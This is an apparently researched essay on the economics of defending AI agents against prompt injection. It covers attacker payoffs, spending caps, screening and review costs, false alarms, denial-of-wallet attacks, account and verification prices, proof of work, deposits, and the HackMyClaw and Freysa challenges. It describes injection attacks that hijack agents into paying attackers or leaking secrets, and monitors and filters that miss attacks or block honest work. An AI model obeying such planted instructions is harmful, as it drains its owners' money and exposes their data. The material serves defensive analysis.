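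Suppose a hijacked agent tries to send an attacker $5,000, and middlemen or selling costs take 10 percent of whatever gets out. Suppose also that banks reverse 80 percent of fraudulent transfers, as in Krebs's five cases, that a cap stops anything above $200, and that owners given two days cancel three quarters of fraudulent payments. The last column uses the $2,000 discovery cost from the earlier example.

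| Payment | m | Attacker's income per success | Successes needed to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, no limits | 0.90 | $4,500 | 1 |
| Bank transfer, no limits | 0.18 | $900 | 3 |
| Cryptocurrency, $200 cap | 0.036 | $180 | 12 |
| Cryptocurrency, $200 cap and two-day delay | 0.009 | $45 | 45 |
| Bank transfer, $200 cap | 0.0072 | $36 | 56 |

Even $36 pays for 360,000 messages at a hundredth of a cent each, so these measures rarely make one more message unprofitable. Instead, they make the discovery cost harder to recover. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the attacker has to reach about 100 agents in the first row and 5,600 in the last. Having to reach 5,600 would stop an attack on one company's custom-built agent, but might not stop an attack on a popular product with a million users.

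A spending cap has to be enforced by software the agent can't change, or an attacker who controls the agent can have it raise the limit. Even then, a cap of $200 a day lets an unnoticed attack empty a $5,000 wallet in 25 days. Delays also interfere with some honest uses. A two-day wait is a small nuisance for a refund, but it would make a trading agent that reacts to news useless.

Caps may also push attackers toward payments too small for owners to notice. Florêncio and Herley doubt that this works against a single bank customer. A thief who wants $10,000 in payments of $10 needs a thousand of them, and the chance of detection on each must be below 0.07 percent for the thief to have an even chance of finishing undetected. But a thief can instead take $10 from each of a thousand agents with different owners, and a complaint from one owner doesn't alert the others. The payment company can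 notice more easily because all the payments go to the same few recipients. It can hold back money from new recipients for a few weeks, as card processors do with risky merchants, and freeze the whole amount when the first complaints arrive.

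## What it costs the defender to read hostile messages

An attacker may pay only a hundredth of a cent to send a message, but the agent's owner must pay to read it, whether or not the attack works. This reading cost, d, depends mainly on how far the message gets. A well-defended agent may check each message with a cheap filter and a screening model before the main model reads it and calls tools, and may send doubtful cases to a person.

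### The price of each step

The filter can be a list of rules or a small statistical program. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) timed one such program at 1.19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a call to a language model. That program looked for agents that falsely report success, but an injection filter of similar size should be about as fast, and a millisecond of processor time costs the owner almost nothing.

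Screening models cost more, though still very little. *Escalate or Close* (2026) priced two of them, Jev and Clef, for a service that receives ten million requests a day. Jev would cost about $93,000 a year, or roughly 0.0025 cents per request, and Clef would cost about $614,000, or roughly 0.017 cents per request. These were web requests of at most 1,000 characters, so a long email would cost several times as much to screen.

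The table compares the cost of each step with an attacker's cost of $0.0001 per attempt. The cost of human review assumes two minutes of work at the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used.

| Step | Cost per message | Multiple of the attempt cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | Almost nothing | Almost 0 |
| Screening model | 0.0025 to 0.017 cents | 0.25 to 1.7 |
| Main model reads an email | 5 to 8 cents | 500 to 800 |
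| Ordinary session with tool calls | 1.4 cents | 140 |
| Human review | $1.10 | 11,000 |

The email price comes from the HackMyClaw challenge, described below, and the session price comes from *Persistent Billable State*. The two prices are for different models and tasks, so they don't show that using tools is cheaper than reading email.

How the owner handles suspicious messages affects the cost more than the price of the screen does. Suppose reading an email costs 8.3 cents and the screen catches 80 percent of hostile messages. If software discards those messages, the average hostile message costs the owner 1.7 cents. If a person checks each caught message first, the average rises to about 90 cents, nearly 11 times the cost with no screen.

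### What 6,000 hostile emails cost one owner

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address, posted the address on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and challenged readers to make the assistant reveal a file of secrets. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal agent. Its instructions, about fifteen lines long, were to keep the file secret and not to obey commands in emails. It had also been told not to reply without its owner's approval, but according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), no technical barrier enforced this.

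Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports that 1,600 people sent the agent 4,000 emails in the first three days. Processing them cost $200, or 5 cents each. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without obtaining the secrets, and the bill had reached $500, or about 8 cents per attempt.

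Besides adding to the model bill, the volume of email led Google's fraud detection to suspend the assistant's account, and Irarrázaval needed three days to get it back. A business could easily lose more than $500 from three days without email. To save money, Irarrázaval had the assistant check its inbox every three hours instead of every hour, and decided not to answer failed attempts.

If we count their time, the participants who sent those 6,000 emails probably spent far more than the owner did. At one minute per email, the writing would have taken 100 hours, worth about $3,400 at the average American wage. A machine could have sent the same emails for about 60 cents, so reading costs much more than sending only when the attacker automates the writing.

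The challenge was easier to withstand than a real attack. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks, it also began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant that gets one hostile email among thousands of honest ones would have less reason to be suspicious.

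Senders also learned little from failure because the assistant didn't answer them. Most attempts were isolated messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. The prize reached $1,000 only on February 26, after most of the emails had arrived, so anyone with a valuable new attack had good reason to save it for something else.

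The 6,000 failed attempts weren't independent, because the assistant remembered earlier attacks and people sent variations of their own emails. If they had been, they would show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was below one in 2,000. Even at that rate, an email would earn an attacker who makes $100 per success an average of 5 cents, or 500 times the cost of sending it. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

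### When the bill itself is the target

The participants in HackMyClaw ran up a bill by accident, whereas a denial of wallet attacker does it on purpose.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attack on agents built on six language models, which used a tool the attacker controlled. The attack made the models write 65 to 658 times as many tokens. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and other work on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed. The agents usually still completed the user's task, so a customer who looked only at the answer would notice nothing wrong. Three monitors that looked for suspicious behavior each flagged less than 3 percent of the attacks.

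The 658-fold increase raised the average output from 87 tokens to about 57,000. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the cost of the output would go from about a hundredth of a cent to 9 cents. With an expensive model, the longer output could cost over a dollar, but an attacker would still need thousands of sessions to do much damage to a company.

*Persistent Billable State* measured the total cost, including the text that models read. Attack sessions cost 82 cents on average, and ordinary ones 1.4 cents. The $3.40 session mentioned earlier was an extreme case. Only nine ordinary sessions were priced, so others could cost more than the 2.5-cent maximum among those nine.

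Reading becomes expensive in long sessions because an agent usually sends the model its whole history at every step. If the session starts with P tokens and each tool result adds T, then over N model calls the model reads

**total tokens read = N × P + [N(N − 1)/2] × T**

With P and T both at 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten calls and 210,000 over twenty. Doubling the number of calls therefore nearly quadruples the cost of reading, even without an attack.

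In both studies the attacker controlled an outside tool that the agent already used. Someone who can only send the agent an email may not be able to raise its costs as much. Denial of wallet also works only when somebody else pays. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers who use a commercial model directly are billed for their own tokens, so they mostly hurt themselves by making it write at length. When such requests made up 50 to 75 percent of the load on a test server, other users waited only 3 to 6 percent longer for the first word of a reply. A different attack, aimed at the server's software, lengthened that wait by 75 to 742 times, so companies that run their own servers still have to worry about slowdowns.

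### Which spending caps held

The simplest protection is to stop a session when it gets too expensive. *Persistent Billable State* combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth between steps, the number of tool calls, and total spending. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings. In 25 live sessions, they stopped 23 attacks before the next model call, and the provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two.

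Fixed limits also interrupt legitimate work. The moderate limit on consecutive tool calls cut off all 60 legitimate runs that needed eight to twelve steps. Applying that limit only when the session's history was growing abnormally solved the problem, and the four limits still stopped every recorded attack.

The spending limit had a similar weakness. An agent finished 13 of 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed cap of 10 cents, but 22 when the budget started at 10 cents and rose to 13 or 16 as the work progressed. The software running the agent released more money only after checking that each milestone was real, and it didn't count the agent's own reports of progress. Average spending rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents per task.

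Attacks can still succeed under a cap. Zhou and colleagues found that they used up most of what even tight limits allowed. If an ordinary session costs 1.4 cents and the cap is 10 cents, an attacker can still multiply the bill by about seven. But causing $10,000 of damage would take about 100,000 sessions at the cap, compared with about 2,900 at $3.40 each.

Owners can also shorten the history that the model rereads. In *Persistent Billable State*, keeping every tool result in full cost 21 to 36 percent more than deleting or summarizing old ones. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the two models tested completed only 2 of 12 each when old results were deleted, but 10 and 11 of 12 when they were summarized.

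These protections seem to be rare. Of 3,830 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, only 71 had visible signs of at least one of the four limits, and none had signs of all four. Some owners may set limits elsewhere, such as in their account with the model provider.

### Why most alarms are false

Screening has another cost, because every filter flags some honest messages. When attacks are rare, these false alarms can greatly outnumber the real ones.

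Suppose one message in 10,000 is hostile. A million messages then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 honest messages. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest messages raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each attack, even if it catches every attack. In general,

**share of alarms that are real = r × h / [r × h + f × (1 − h)]**

where h is the share of messages that are hostile, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of honest messages it wrongly flags.

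*StepShield* (2026) made this calculation for two monitors that watch for misbehaving agents, using test data in which 8.1 percent of cases were bad. One monitor caught 95.4 percent of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, so 60 percent of its alarms were real. The other caught 86 percent of the bad cases but wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms were real. If just one case in 10,000 were bad, the better monitor would raise about 590 alarms for each real problem it caught.

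The next table shows the cost of reviewing these alarms for a million messages, 100 of them hostile, with a filter that catches 80 of the attacks. A person reviews every alarm, at $1.10 each. The last column shows how much harm a successful attack would have to cause for the review to pay for itself, assuming that 1 percent of hostile messages would succeed without the filter.

| Honest messages flagged | False alarms | Cost of review | Cost per attack caught | Harm per success needed |
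|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | $55,000 | $690 | $69,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $11,000 | $140 | $14,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,200 | $15 | $1,500 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $200 | $2.50 | $250 |

Running Jev on all million messages would add only about $25. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the screening model's price, so the owner should be willing to pay more for a model that raises fewer false alarms. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, reviewing every alarm makes sense for an agent that can send large payments but not for one that issues $50 refunds.

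Instead of paying for review, an owner can have software discard every flagged message, but this loses business when the messages are honest. If each honest message is worth an average of $2 in profit, losing 10,000 of them costs $20,000, which is more than the $11,000 for review. If each is worth 20 cents, the loss is only $2,000 and discarding is cheaper. The owner might also let the agent answer flagged messages without access to payments or private files. A customer whose message was flagged by mistake would then wait longer for a refund but still get a prompt reply.

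Attackers can also target human review. Someone who spends $1 on 10,000 hostile messages could create $8,800 of work if the filter catches 80 percent of them and a person checks each message it catches. The reviewers may stop paying attention long before they finish. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who see too many alerts start to approve actions without really checking them.

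### How often current filters get it wrong

Existing filters raise false alarms at widely different rates. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on text that tools had returned to agents. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacks present. The first two columns of figures are for AgentDojo, with each filter at its normal setting. The last two show how many injections each filter caught when Liu adjusted it to flag 1 percent of harmless text.

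| Filter | Harmless tool results flagged | Tasks interrupted | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2% | 69% | 58% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 18% | 72% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 0.5% | 10% |

The PIGuard filter classified a message confirming a password change as an attack, with full confidence. An agent reads several tool results during one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the work, so PIGuard interrupted 60 percent of tasks even though it flagged 30 percent of results. Even a filter that wrongly flags only 1 percent of results would interrupt about 18 percent of tasks with 20 results, if its mistakes were independent.

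Published scores can hide these problems. PIGuard had the best result of any filter on a third benchmark, BIPIA, where it caught 95 percent of attacks at the same 1 percent false-alarm rate. Its developers had trained it on complete examples from that benchmark, though not on the attacks in the test. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on other material that resembled what agents read.

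Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 339 harmless tool results, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.9 percent. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7 percent of harmless results. At that rate, if one item in 10,000 is hostile, even the best filter in the study would raise about 70 false alarms per attack. Liu's attacks came from fixed lists, so attackers who adapt to a filter would probably get past it more often.

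*AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed list, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. The unprotected model had already resisted more than 90 percent of the fixed attacks, so the owner would have lost more than a third of the agent's useful work for a modest gain.

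A layered defense can disrupt normal use much less. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defenses preserved 94.3 percent of normal performance and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of harmless documents, often because they were technical manuals containing instructions. Checking the model's response as well as the incoming document let the system recover from some of these mistakes. But a 5.7 percent false alarm rate would be far too high if a person had to review every alarm.

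### Computing and delay

Developers have greatly reduced the computing that some screening requires. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model, cut the success rate of jailbreaks in Anthropic's test from 86 to 4.4 percent. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models, they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic estimates that a later version adds only about 1 percent, and over a month of real traffic that version refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. The classifiers look for misuse by the user, so a filter for injections might not achieve the same rates. OpenAI has accepted more overhead for its Astra model and monitors every session that uses tools, despite what it calls a significant computing cost.

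Defenders can save money by using a crude filter to limit which messages reach the screening model. In *Escalate or Close*, a set of rules passed only the most suspicious 20 percent of traffic to the screening model, Jev. The combination still caught at least 89 percent of each kind of attack in the main test, but only 73 percent of recent attacks, compared with 98 percent for Jev alone, because the rules did not flag many of them. At a service with ten million requests a day, the filter would save about $74,000 a year before the cost of running the rules, so a single expensive attack that it missed could cancel the saving.

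Delay varies even more than price. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents protected by small classifiers ran about as fast as unprotected ones, while defenses that made extra calls to a language model were noticeably slower. The slowest designs kept untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans its actions, and took 10 to 100 times as long as an unprotected agent. That delay could be acceptable for overnight bookkeeping, but probably not for a customer waiting in a chat window.

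Shahriar and colleagues report published overheads ranging from 0.06 milliseconds for a lightweight defense to half an hour for a system that investigates past attacks. They warn against ranking defenses by these figures, because each comes from a different task and machine. Only 18 of the 92 defense papers they analyzed reported security, usefulness, delay and token use together, so a buyer usually has to measure all four on their own agent.

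### When scale favors the defender

Google, like OpenAI, can spread the cost of finding attacks over all its customers. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gmail, Docs and its other office software. Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already in a central catalog, and generate variants to train and test the defenses. For urgent threats, they can change the rules for links and tool use without waiting to retrain a model.

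High message volume also justifies spending on cheaper screening. Suppose a developer spends $1 million to cut a screen's computing overhead from 23.7 to 1 percent. If the main model costs 8.3 cents per message, the developer saves about 1.9 cents per message and recovers the money after 53 million messages. That would take less than a week for a service with ten million messages a day, but about 145 years for a company with 1,000 a day.

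A provider's greatest advantage is that it sees the same message many times. A single company pays $1.10 to have a person check a suspicious email, 11,000 times what the attacker paid to send it. If 11,000 of a provider's customers receive the same email and a person checks it once, the review costs a hundredth of a cent per copy, the same as the attacker paid. With a million copies, the attacker has spent $100 and the provider still only $1.10. One check can also clear a newsletter or an order confirmation for everyone who receives it, which greatly reduces the cost of false alarms.

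The provider has to recognize the copies, though, which is harder when the attacker rewords each one. It also needs permission to compare messages across customers, and some won't give it for confidential mail. If an attacker sends a single email to one company's custom-built agent, there are no other copies to find, so that company has to pay for the whole review itself.

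## Rate limits, fees and identity checks as a price on each attempt

Making messages cheaper to read saves the owner money, but the attacker still pays only a hundredth of a cent to send each one. The owner can also try to raise the attacker's cost.

The obvious way is to charge strangers, but few businesses want to ask customers for money before answering a question. A rate limit can have a similar effect without any payment. Suppose an account costs the attacker *a* and allows *k* attempts before the owner blocks it. If *c* is the cost of an attempt before counting accounts, each attempt now costs

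**c + a/k**

If an account costs 26 cents and lasts for five messages, each attempt costs about 5.2 cents, about 520 times the cost of sending the message alone. If a successful attack leaves the attacker with $100, the break-even success rate rises from one in a million to about one in 1,900.

Instead of fixing *k* in advance, the owner can close an account the first time a filter catches an attack. If the filter catches each attack with probability *q*, the account lasts 1/q attempts on average, so each attempt costs c + aq. With the same 26-cent account and a filter that catches 80 percent of attacks, each attempt costs about 21 cents. But if the filter also flags 1 percent of honest messages, a customer who sends 50 messages has about a 40 percent chance of losing their account. Closing accounts only after several flags protects such customers but gives attackers more attempts per account.

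A daily limit slows an attacker but may not cost them much. If each account can send ten messages a day, an attacker who wants to make 100,000 attempts in one day needs 10,000 accounts, which cost $2,600 at 26 cents each. An attacker who can wait 100 days needs only 100 accounts, which cost $26, as long as nobody closes them. Daily limits therefore work best when the owner notices attacks quickly.

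### What accounts cost

Attackers can buy accounts instead of creating them. The oldest part of this trade is the sale of answers to CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight services and signed up as workers with two of the services' suppliers.

The services employed people in countries with low wages, and competition had quickly pushed down their pay. Job advertisements offered up to $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, but typically 75 cents by 2010. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86 to 89 percent of their answers right.

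At the lowest price for solving one, a CAPTCHA added a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account. Motoyama and colleagues assumed that pharmacy spam earned about a thousandth of a cent per message, so a new webmail account had to send about 100 messages to cover its CAPTCHA. A provider could make the spam unprofitable by closing accounts before they reached that number. But an attacker who makes $100 from each hijacked agent would recover the same tenth of a cent per account even if only one account in 100,000 succeeded.

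Software could also solve some CAPTCHAs, but it was rarely worth writing. In the researchers' example, a program that costs $10,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time has to attempt 65 million puzzles before it becomes cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. AI models that can read many kinds of images weaken this defense, since an attacker no longer needs a new program for each new type of puzzle.

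Complete accounts were cheap too. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) followed 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. In the months they were active, these merchants registered 10 to 20 percent of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000. The typical price was $40 per thousand accounts, according to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police.

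SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create* reports that the researchers bought about 121,000 accounts over ten months and shared their findings with Twitter, which suspended more than 95 percent of the suspect accounts. If a buyer loses 95 percent of a batch before using it, each surviving account effectively costs 80 cents instead of 4. Closing accounts before a merchant sells them therefore raises *a*, and closing them after a few messages lowers *k*.

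Many services now text a code to a new user's phone. Vendors get around this with banks of SIM cards that receive the codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index that tracks what these vendors charge to verify an account on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the United Kingdom, 26 cents in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

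The table applies the formula to these prices, again with a sending cost of a hundredth of a cent and $100 per success. The prices are from different years and cover different things, since a phone verification is only one part of a working account.

| What the attacker buys | Price | Cost per attempt, 5 attempts each | Break-even success rate, 5 attempts each | Break-even success rate, 1 attempt each |
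|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA answer, 2010 | 0.1 cents | 0.03 cents | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Twitter account, 2013 | 4 cents | 0.8 cents | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| UK phone verification | 10 cents | 2 cents | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| US phone verification | 26 cents | 5.2 cents | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 380 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | 99 cents | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

In Claude Opus 5's July 2026 benchmark, roughly one in 500 single attempts succeeded. At that rate, a US phone check makes an attack unprofitable if each account gets one attempt, but not if it gets five. If one attack in 20 succeeds, the attacker still makes a profit of about 7 cents per attempt, even at the Japanese price with one attempt per account.

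The attacker can also choose which country the phone number comes from. If a US company accepts foreign numbers, the attacker pays the price in the cheapest country it accepts, so the 26 cents applies only if the company requires American numbers. WhatsApp and Telegram verifications cost $1.02 and 89 cents on average, far more than the 8 cents for Meta's accounts. Other users can see the phone number on these two apps, so an influence campaign needs numbers from the country it is targeting. Demand also affects prices, which rose by 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram before national elections.

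Small companies may get less protection from phone checks than these averages suggest. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so vendors can recover its cost by selling verifications for popular platforms such as Facebook, then sell one for an obscure company's agent at very little extra cost. Failed verifications can raise the price attackers effectively pay. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 26-cent verification effectively costs $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second.

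Governments can raise these prices too. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and vendors then stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025. Vendors based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

### Where limits on accounts fail

An attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need an account with the agent's owner. The agent fetches the page while working for a legitimate user, and a rate limit counts the request against that user. A strict limit may reduce how many pages the agent reads, but the attacker pays nothing extra.

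Planting the text may still require an account on another site, such as one that publishes product reviews. If the account costs *a* and each of its *k* posts reaches *n* agents, it adds about *a*/(*kn*) per agent reached, on top of the cost of writing the posts. A 26-cent account with five posts, each read by 1,000 agents, adds about five thousandths of a cent per agent. The review site could raise this cost by checking its users more carefully, but the agent's owner can't make it do so.

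Another option is to limit the total number of messages an agent accepts from all strangers combined, which an attacker can't get around with fake accounts. But an attacker can use up the whole allowance and shut out other strangers, which may be what a business rival wants. If the limit is 100 messages a day and each message costs a hundredth of a cent, using it up would cost one cent a day.

Randomness helps attackers who have many identities. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) studies contests that pay anyone, human or AI, who improves a piece of code. If the test that measures improvement is noisy, a contestant can resubmit a useless change under new names until it passes by luck. The paper proposes charging a fee for each submission and basing the payment on fresh runs of the test, which removes the expected profit from resubmitting useless changes.

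The owner of a refund agent could apply the second part of this idea by running every approved request again in a new session before paying the refund. The extra run might cost a cent or two. An attack that works 10 percent of the time at random would pass both runs only 1 percent of the time, but many attacks are more reliable. In the 2026 contest that Dziemian and colleagues organized, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, so a second run would have stopped at most about half of them.

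A per-person cap may have little effect on the total even when identities are harder to obtain. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, because AI had helped to double submissions in two years. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October. The cap affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers in a month, and co-authors may be able to take turns submitting. Submissions might have risen even faster without the cap, so one month's figures can't show that it had no effect. But they do show that a limit on each person doesn't limit the total when new people keep submitting.

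### Charging in computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed a way to deter junk mail without charging money. The sender's computer must solve a moderately hard puzzle before its email is accepted, an approach now called *proof of work*. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. It depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse one solution for a million people.

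A later system, Hashcash, shows how this works. A hash function turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The sender adds a number to the message details and computes the hash, then tries other numbers until the hash starts with *z* zeros in binary. This takes 2^z tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the sender's work. The recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer.

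Under Dwork and Naor's proposal, recipients would keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no puzzle. An authority would also hold a secret shortcut for solving puzzles, so that it could send legitimate bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, for a fee.

Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), asked how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Laurie and Clayton thought the price of sending spam could rise to 0.1 cents per message, because some advertised goods had profit margins high enough to cover it. At that price a machine needs 2,000 messages a day to earn $2. To keep it below that number, each puzzle has to take at least

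**86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000 messages = 43 seconds**

They then considered spammers who steal computing time from other people's machines. Suppose spammers control a million infected computers, and the goal is to cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate email. With 25 billion legitimate emails a day, that allows 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per infected machine, so the puzzle for each message has to take 346 seconds.

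The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the average user could have stayed within either limit. But some honest people send far more than average, and many send their mail in bursts after switching on the computer. Laurie and Clayton examined about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the 346-second puzzle would have inconvenienced 13 percent of them and the 43-second puzzle 5 percent. They concluded that a puzzle for every email couldn't stop spam without stopping a significant amount of honest mail.

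(These figures come from the corrected version of September 2004. The first version, from May, contained an arithmetic error.)

Several researchers replied that senders needn't all do the same amount of computing. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring computing work only for email that a filter considers suspicious. Debin Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), proposed requiring a lot of work from newcomers and known spammers and little from senders with a good record. In Liu's simulation, a filter caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest mail. The average spam message took 349 seconds of computing and the average honest one took 52. The honest average was that high partly because a single false alarm also increased the work required for the sender's next several emails.

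Liu's proposal suits email better than requiring the same proof of work from every sender, but it relies mostly on the filter and the reputation system. It also depends on the original May figures and on detecting a hijacked machine within minutes. Until the hijacking is detected, a trusted sender's machine can send spam with little proof of work. An article on CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable for email.

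The price a puzzle adds to each attempt is too low to deter attacks on agents. If an hour of processor time costs three cents, a puzzle that takes 346 seconds costs about 0.3 cents. An attempt with a 1 percent chance of earning $100 is worth $1, so a puzzle would have to occupy a processor for about 33 hours to remove the profit, which is longer than any customer would wait for an answer.

Proof of work came back in 2025 as a defense against AI companies' crawlers, which were straining websites' servers. Site owners began installing programs such as Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a short puzzle before it shows the page. This can discourage careless crawlers that request every page again and again, and it stops simple ones that can't run the puzzle. But the computing is cheap for anyone determined to get in. If each puzzle takes one second, solving a million of them costs about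 $8 at three cents per processor hour. In August 2025 Codeberg, a site that hosts program code, reported that crawlers had started solving its puzzles.

Such puzzles protect a website from machines that read it. The owner of an agent that reads the web needs protection from the pages the agent reads. An attacker who plants instructions on a page wants agents to read them, so the attacker won't add a puzzle.

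### Deposits and small payments

A refundable deposit can cost attackers much more than it costs honest senders. In *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed that strangers deposit a small sum with each email. The recipient reads the message and can then keep the money or return it. Senders who expect recipients to want their email risk little, while someone who sends millions of unwanted messages loses most of the deposits.

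The same idea could work for an agent. If the owner keeps a deposit of D dollars whenever a filter flags the message, the average cost is

**c + qD for an attacker, and fD for an honest sender**

where *q* is the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* is the share of honest messages it wrongly flags. With a $1 deposit, a filter that catches 80 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of honest messages costs attackers 80 cents per attempt and honest senders one cent. A flat fee that charged attackers the same 80 cents would charge everyone else 80 cents too.

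Even so, a $1 deposit isn't enough against an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time and earns $100. The deposit would have to be about $1.25 to remove the profit, and higher if the filter missed more attacks. Honest senders also need a way to pay, and they have to trust the owner, who would make money by keeping deposits that should be returned. As with a spending cap, software that the agent can't change has to control the deposits.

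Payment systems that could support small charges now exist. In 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a program attach a payment in digital currency to a web request. The same year, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a service that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each page. Both use the web's "payment required" response code, which its designers had reserved decades earlier.

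A company could charge strangers whose software contacts its agent. The fees that websites charge crawlers do nothing against planted text, since an attacker can offer the page for free. Fees also deter attackers less when they pay with stolen money. If an attacker buys stolen payment details for 5 percent of the funds in the account, a $1 fee costs the attacker about five cents until the payment company notices.

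### What happened when an agent charged for every attempt

Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024 as a game, controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to make it release the money. The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78 percent with each one, to a maximum of $4,500. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won $47,316.

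The fees form a geometric series, so their total should have been

**$10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000**

Together, the players therefore paid more than the prize was worth. They may have paid more than this, because the pot started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, and 70 percent of the fees went into it. Reaching the final pot of $47,316 would then have taken about $63,000 in fees. Players paid in ether, and changes in its dollar value may explain some of the difference.

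On average, a message cost between $110 and $131 and earned $98 of the prize. The Block's later article *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the final fee as $449, but even at that price the winner could have sent about 100 messages and made a profit.

The rising fee also deterred attackers less than it seemed to, because the pot rose with it. The table uses the published formula and the $3,000 starting pot.

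| Message | Fee | Pot before the message | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.3% |
| 101 | $22 | $4,050 | 0.5% |
| 201 | $47 | $6,350 | 0.7% |
| 301 | $103 | $11,300 | 0.9% |
| 401 | $224 | $22,200 | 1.0% |
| 482 | $420 | $39,800 | 1.1% |

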